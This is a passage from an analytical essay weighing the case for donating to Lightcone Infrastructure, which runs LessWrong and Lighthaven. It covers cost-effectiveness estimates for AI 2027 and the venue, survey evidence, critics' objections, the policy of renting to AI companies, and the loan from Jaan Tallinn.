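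The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to announce its next recommendations in September 2026. It expected to distribute $10M to $20M through the main track of that round, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. SFF had given the same range for its entire 2025 round and then recommended $34.3M.

### Money from AI company staff

Habryka gave a 35% chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026. That now looks too low, though one event can't show that a probability was wrong. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, according to *Fortune*'s article that month, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Habryka had expected employees to be able to sell a lot of stock in 2026 even without a public offering, because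 he thought Anthropic would arrange a major buy-back. Anthropic had promised to add three dollars for every dollar that early employees donated.

Lightcone might therefore have many more potential donors, but Habryka did not want AI company staff to supply more than about 40% of its funding.

A reader thought Habryka was too worried, because twenty or more independent-minded employees, especially from different companies, would be much less likely than a single foundation to withdraw their money all at once. Habryka agreed that this would be better than relying entirely on Open Philanthropy, but he regretted having relied on it so much in the first place. He still thought the employees could coordinate to stop giving.

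He made an exception for safety staff at Google DeepMind, whose money would not count towards the limit. Most of them work in London, where he thought there was less social pressure to act together, and he considered them the most independent of their company's financial interests. A reader who agreed pointed out that DeepMind's staff were unlikely to receive a windfall like Anthropic's.

Habryka also rejected a suggestion that the community plan a replacement forum that Coefficient Giving would be willing to fund. He did not want shared infrastructure to depend on "random US political drama".

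With a $2M budget, Lightcone could take up to $800,000 a year from AI company staff under the 40% limit. It would have to raise the other $1.2M elsewhere, which is more than four fifths of what the 2025 appeal raised on every.org. Habryka expected this to become easier because Anthropic employees would fund other charities, freeing those charities' existing donors to support Lightcone.

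## The argument for donating and the objections to it

Habryka told readers that Lightcone was probably the best way they had to turn money into a better future for humanity. His argument has three premises:

1. Lightcone's work does a great deal of good.
2. Most large funders stay away for political or institutional reasons, not because they doubt the work.
3. A dollar from an individual therefore does unusually much, because no foundation will fill the gap.

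He also thought that people who benefit from LessWrong and Lighthaven should pay something back. That is a reason to give even if other charities do more good per dollar, and it persuaded several donors who were unsure about his other arguments.

### AI 2027 and the other websites

Lightcone's most visible work in 2025 was the website for the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*. About 5 million people visited the website that year, slightly more than visited LessWrong, and the US vice president read the scenario.

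Lightcone Infrastructure estimated the value of *AI 2027* by comparing it with 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good. 80,000 Hours judges its work partly by the hours people spend on its material. In its latest report, it reported 578,733 hours, on a budget of about $15M a year. Visitors to the *AI 2027* site had spent 745,423 hours there by December 2025. Habryka concluded that anyone who thought 80,000 Hours was worth its budget should have been willing to pay at least $15M for *AI 2027*.

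The result for Lightcone depends on its share of the credit, which Habryka put at 30% and the AI Futures team put closer to 15%. The last column compares each result with the $2.1M that donors would have had to cover in 2025 without the postponed interest.

| Lightcone's share | Value of that share | Multiple of $2.1M |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Habryka) | $4.5M | 2.1 |
| 15% (AI Futures team) | $2.25M | 1.1 |

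Habryka wrote that *AI 2027* would justify Lightcone's full budget two to three times over. With the lower share, it would justify the budget about once, which is still impressive for one website if an hour on it is worth as much as an hour with 80,000 Hours.

There are reasons to doubt the comparison with 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours also gives one-to-one advice and runs a job board, so its articles and videos cost less than $15M. People who read career advice may also be more likely to act on it. Habryka anticipated this objection, replying that 80,000 Hours counts the hours people spend watching its video about *AI 2027*, which made up a large part of its total. This suggests that 80,000 Hours values time spent on the video and time spent on career advice similarly, but it doesn't show that 80,000 Hours is right to do so.

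Habryka's other comparisons vary widely. Buying 10 million page views through online advertising would have cost about $20M, but running ads on the site would have earned only about $20,000. The whole project cost roughly $750,000, including the writers' work. He called these estimates rough sanity checks, and they are of little use beyond that.

Lightcone built two other notable websites in 2025. One promoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book from MIRI, and Habryka claimed about 7% of the credit for the book's impact. The other presented *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the Democratic Party to moderate its positions and pay more attention to what voters want. Lightcone built that site within a week, and Habryka thought it might deserve 35% of the credit. The report's team asked him to add a disclaimer that hiring Lightcone did not mean endorsing its views or other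 work.

All of this evidence is also about past work. A donor in December 2025 could fund only the sequel to *AI 2027* and whatever else Lightcone did next, and few websites get as much attention as *AI 2027* did.

### Whether the attention did good

Habryka acknowledged that reaching many people does not show that Lightcone's work is beneficial. In his estimates, he assumed that the ideas Lightcone spread will improve the world, which he said was not at all obvious. He had his own objections to *AI 2027*, including that its more hopeful ending made aligning a superintelligent AI look far too easy. One of his staff was not sure whether the scenario had done more good than harm.

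The same problem applies to LessWrong. Habryka believes that its ideas have heavily influenced leaders at at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If those companies are making the world more dangerous, as he thinks, the site's influence on their leaders is weak evidence that it has helped. When Lightcone opened its 2024 appeal, Habryka wrote that the wider community had probably done about as much harm as good, and that he didn't know which was greater. He credited Lightcone with reducing the harm as well as adding to the good.

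A donor who gave $10,000 in 2024 suggested that LessWrong might have tied the dangers of AI to "nerdy weirdos", and that politicians might take those dangers more seriously if they heard about them mainly from respected professors. The donor still considered Lightcone one of the best places to give.

So the first premise is well supported if it means that Lightcone has had a large influence. Whether a donor thinks that influence has been good depends much more on their existing views about AI and the people who write about it.

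### What Lighthaven is worth to its clients

The estimate of Lighthaven's value has a firmer basis, because it starts from what organisers said they would pay. Under the pricing method Lightcone used in 2024, an event that cost it $100 to host was worth about $200 to the organiser, who paid $150, so the event was worth about a third more than its price. Applying that ratio to expected 2025 revenue of about $3.1M gives a value of about $4.1M, compared with costs of $3.6M.

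Organisers thus received about $1M more in value than they paid, while donors covered a gap of about $0.4M. This is a good return if the campus would otherwise have closed and if the organisers' work is worth funding. Habryka stated the second condition explicitly. A donor who wouldn't give to the groups that meet at Lighthaven has little reason to subsidise their venue.

The ratio came from groups Lightcone already knew, and Habryka assumed it held for everyone else. But organisers had a reason to understate what they would pay, because a higher answer raised their price. The estimate also has room for error, because at Lighthaven's actual revenue, the campus would be worth its cost if organisers valued events at 13% more than they paid, not 33%.

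The 2025 figure may not carry over to 2026, though. MATS, the largest customer, was moving its summer programme elsewhere, and the groups that replaced it might benefit less from the campus.

### The Open Philanthropy surveys

For LessWrong, the best evidence comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy invited people who seemed to be doing promising work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks, and asked what had helped them get into that work. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023.

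In 2020, Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be, then compared the results with what each organisation had spent. LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, 80,000 Hours cost $88, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, including its forum, cost $223. Only SPARC, a summer programme run mostly by volunteers, cost less than LessWrong, at $9.

Open Philanthropy did not share cost figures for 2023, so Habryka divided the number of times people mentioned each project by his estimate of its budget.

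| Project | Mentions | Mentions per $1M |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | 6.8 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | 5.0 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | 3.6 |

Habryka called this an abuse of numbers and concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best alternatives. That seems fair, because Open Philanthropy rounded the mentions to the nearest five, and the rounding alone could put 80,000 Hours ahead. The survey period also ended in early 2023, so the results provide almost no evidence about Lighthaven or *AI 2027*.

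Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, thought the surveys were good evidence that LessWrong had influenced people's careers and work. But Rose warned that the surveys would miss most of the harm, because Open Philanthropy had mainly invited people whose careers had gone well. The answers also can't show whether the same discussions would have happened on another site.

### Why large funders stay away

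The premise about large funders holds up fairly well for LessWrong. Rose still thought highly of the site after Good Ventures withdrew. SFF continued to recommend grants, and the EA Infrastructure Fund made one in 2025. Some newer programmes, including one from the British research agency ARIA, can pay for research but not for the infrastructure that researchers use.

The argument is less convincing for Lightcone's other projects. Rose had no strong view on them, so the surveys and Rose's comment can't show that a foundation free of political worries would fund them.

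Habryka also wrote that the vast majority of people who had thought seriously about existential risk and evaluated Lightcone considered it highly cost-effective. But many of those people know the team. Friendships like those that lead SFF's evaluators to recuse themselves probably affect many informal recommendations too.

Zvi Mowshowitz called Lightcone his top choice in any category and thought it could make good use of more than ten times its current spending. He disclosed that he was on the board of CFAR, Lightcone's former fiscal sponsor, and had long-standing relationships with everyone involved.

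### What another dollar does

Several of the most useful outside opinions predate the 2025 appeal. Rose and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented on the 2024 appeal. Michael Dickens, who writes detailed reviews of charities, published his assessment shortly before that appeal opened.

Rose pointed out that a high average impact does not mean that the next dollar will do much good. LessWrong's users write most of what makes the site useful, so doubling its staff would not double its value. Rose guessed that returns fall more steeply for LessWrong than for many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 10, but called the number "very made-up". If an extra dollar does that much less good than the average one, Lightcone's 6.8 mentions per $1M would fall to between 0.7 and 2.3, below everything else in the table.

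But this reasoning applies best if Lightcone would survive anyway. Below the $1.4M shutdown threshold, donations helped determine whether LessWrong and Lighthaven would continue in their current form, so the average value of the work matters more. Between $1.4M and $2M, they mainly saved Lightcone from an expensive loan and some cuts. Rose's doubts apply most strongly to the third million, which would have paid for new projects and a reserve.

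Greenblatt reached a similar view. He gave $3,000 in 2024, largely because he had benefited from LessWrong and thought its users should share the cost. He suspected that money beyond the roughly $3M Lightcone needed to avoid major cuts would do more good elsewhere. That figure was for a year with two interest payments, and the equivalent for 2026 was about $2M. His comment therefore supports keeping Lightcone going but not meeting the fundraiser's full $3M target.

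Dickens raised a different objection in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024). He thought Lightcone made many kinds of AI safety work somewhat better, but that well-chosen policy work was much more valuable than the average project it helped. He preferred five other groups, and Lightcone was one of five more he would fund if he had more money.

He illustrated this with invented numbers, which the 2025 appeal reprinted. In his example, there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth 1 point, and Lightcone improves all of them by 20%, so Lightcone is worth 2 points. If good policy work is worth 5 points, a donor should fund that instead.

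The example depends heavily on the 20% figure. If Lightcone made everything 50% better instead, it would match policy work. It might also improve policy work itself, for instance by getting officials to read the scenario *AI 2027*. But Dickens did not change his priorities after *AI 2027* came out. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he wrote that his views on most of the groups had not changed and that he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns.

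The case for individual donations was therefore strongest while Lightcone's survival was in doubt. Even then, a donor who shared Dickens's view of policy work could reasonably have given elsewhere.

### Running costs and separate donations

One critic wrote that a website of LessWrong's size could run on a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the $1.4M a year that LessWrong cost. Habryka replied that LessWrong was complex software with a large user base, and that he knew of no comparable site that cost so little. He argued that cheap forums with standard software and little moderation mostly decline, and that LessWrong has to compete with social media companies for writers.

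The $1.4M was the minimum for keeping all of Lightcone open, not just LessWrong. A tenth of it would still not pay for one core employee. A Lightcone staff member said that often only one or two of the core team focused on the site. Their pay would come to roughly $230,000 to $460,000, before servers and other staff. The critic is probably right that Lightcone could keep LessWrong online for much less than it spends. But when LessWrong previously went without active maintenance, its activity fell by at least half, which supports Habryka's claim that a cheap forum would not stay the same forum for long.

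The critic's other complaint was that nobody could donate to LessWrong without also funding Lightcone's other projects. Habryka agreed that this was a problem, though a common one, and compared it to having to buy Google shares to invest in DeepMind. He said earmarking would rarely change anything. If Lightcone already planned to spend $1 million on LessWrong and donors reserved $500,000 for it, Lightcone could put that $500,000 toward the planned spending and use other money for its other projects.

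His reply explains why earmarking would not work but does not make the bundle more attractive. Donors also disagree about which part they would leave out. One reader considered LessWrong a clear success but doubted that it needed more features, and preferred to see Lighthaven expand. Another would have recommended Lighthaven without hesitation but thought LessWrong drew writers away from independent blogs and encouraged groupthink. A donor who thinks one part is harmful has a much stronger reason not to give than one who thinks it is less useful and sees the donation as partly wasted.

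### Lighthaven's clients

Mikhail Samin recommended against donating, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken at a conference at Lighthaven. Samin argued that donors thought they were supporting a place that helped protect humanity, while Lightcone was willing to rent it to AI companies. He knew people who regretted their donations after learning this. He also quoted Habryka as saying in 2024 that he would rent to such companies for a fair price, "and maybe somewhat more as a tax".

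Habryka answered that Lighthaven was a place for open discussion, and that banning people he disagreed with would pressure everyone around him to conform. Another organisation had invited Altman, and many people had good reasons to talk to him. Habryka also denied that the campus was open to anyone who could pay. He sought out clients whose work he valued and charged more for events he thought harmful, potentially much more. Lightcone Infrastructure wrote in the comments that Google DeepMind's alignment team would probably get a substantial discount, Anthropic's would pay a small premium, and an OpenAI team working on more powerful AI would pay a much larger one.

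Samin asked whether this was a new policy, since "somewhat more" did not sound like a very large premium. Habryka replied that the policy had not changed and that his earlier remark covered many kinds of teams.

Open discussion is a good reason to host Altman's talk, but it does not justify renting to a company for work that Habryka thinks endangers the world. Charging the company more only helps if Lightcone can do more good with the money than the event does harm. Samin's narrower request, that donors should know the policy before they give, was reasonable. Habryka partly met it by setting out the policy in a comment thread, but he did not put it in the fundraising appeal itself.

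### A large donor who stopped giving

A commenter who had given $100,000 in the previous round explained why they would not give again. The commenter was almost certainly Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. The commenter had once run the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which Ngo created. Ngo's *my 2025 donations so far* (2025) lists $100,000 to Lightcone first, in roughly chronological order, which fits a gift made before the 2024 appeal closed in January 2025. Both it and the comment also describe a move away from donating on behalf of the wider community.

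The donor respected Habryka's judgement and thought LessWrong deserved money for its past impact alone. But he was unenthusiastic about campaigns to influence the public, *Deciding to Win* and most conferences. He argued that AI companies would get the world's attention anyway, so it was more important to work out what to tell people once they were listening. He also thought it unwise to do so much for political allies who did not want to mention Lightcone's name.

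He would have preferred someone else to run Lighthaven and one or two people to maintain LessWrong, while the rest of the team did research or built something new. A staff member replied that Lightcone already divided its people among projects and had considered putting LessWrong into maintenance mode, but kept deciding against it.

This objection is harder to answer than a complaint about waste, because the donor thought the team was capable but disagreed about what it should do. Habryka values Lightcone's ability to change direction quickly, and *AI 2027* is a good example of why, but it also means donors can't be sure what their money will fund.

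### Tallinn as lender and donor

Jaan Tallinn's company receives about $1M a year from Lightcone in interest on Lighthaven, while SFF, which he largely funds, offered at most $325,000 in matching money. A donor could reasonably ask whether the match was generous when Lightcone owed Tallinn's company about three times as much in interest each year.

Lighthaven's revenue pays part of that interest. In 2025, it covered the venue's upkeep and left about $0.6M, so donors had to cover about $0.4M of the year's payment. SFF also makes ordinary grants to Lightcone. Those it recommended in 2025 without matching conditions came to about $330,000 after Tallinn's deduction. The full match would bring the total to about $655,000, which is still less than the interest.

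The loan from Tallinn's company looks cheap at 5% interest. Lightcone expected to pay about $70,000 a year to borrow against a building worth around $1M, which implies a rate of at least 7%. At 7%, the interest on $20M would be $1.4M a year. Tallinn is also recovering only part of the advance for the FTX settlement, so there is little sign that he is using Lightcone to make money.

Tallinn still has a financial interest in Lightcone's survival. If Lightcone closed and Lighthaven sold for less than the outstanding loan, his company could lose money. SFF's independent evaluators reduce this conflict, but donors should still consider it when weighing his support. He could also help Lightcone far more by lowering the loan's interest rate than by matching donations, since a cut from 5% to 3% would save it $400,000 a year.
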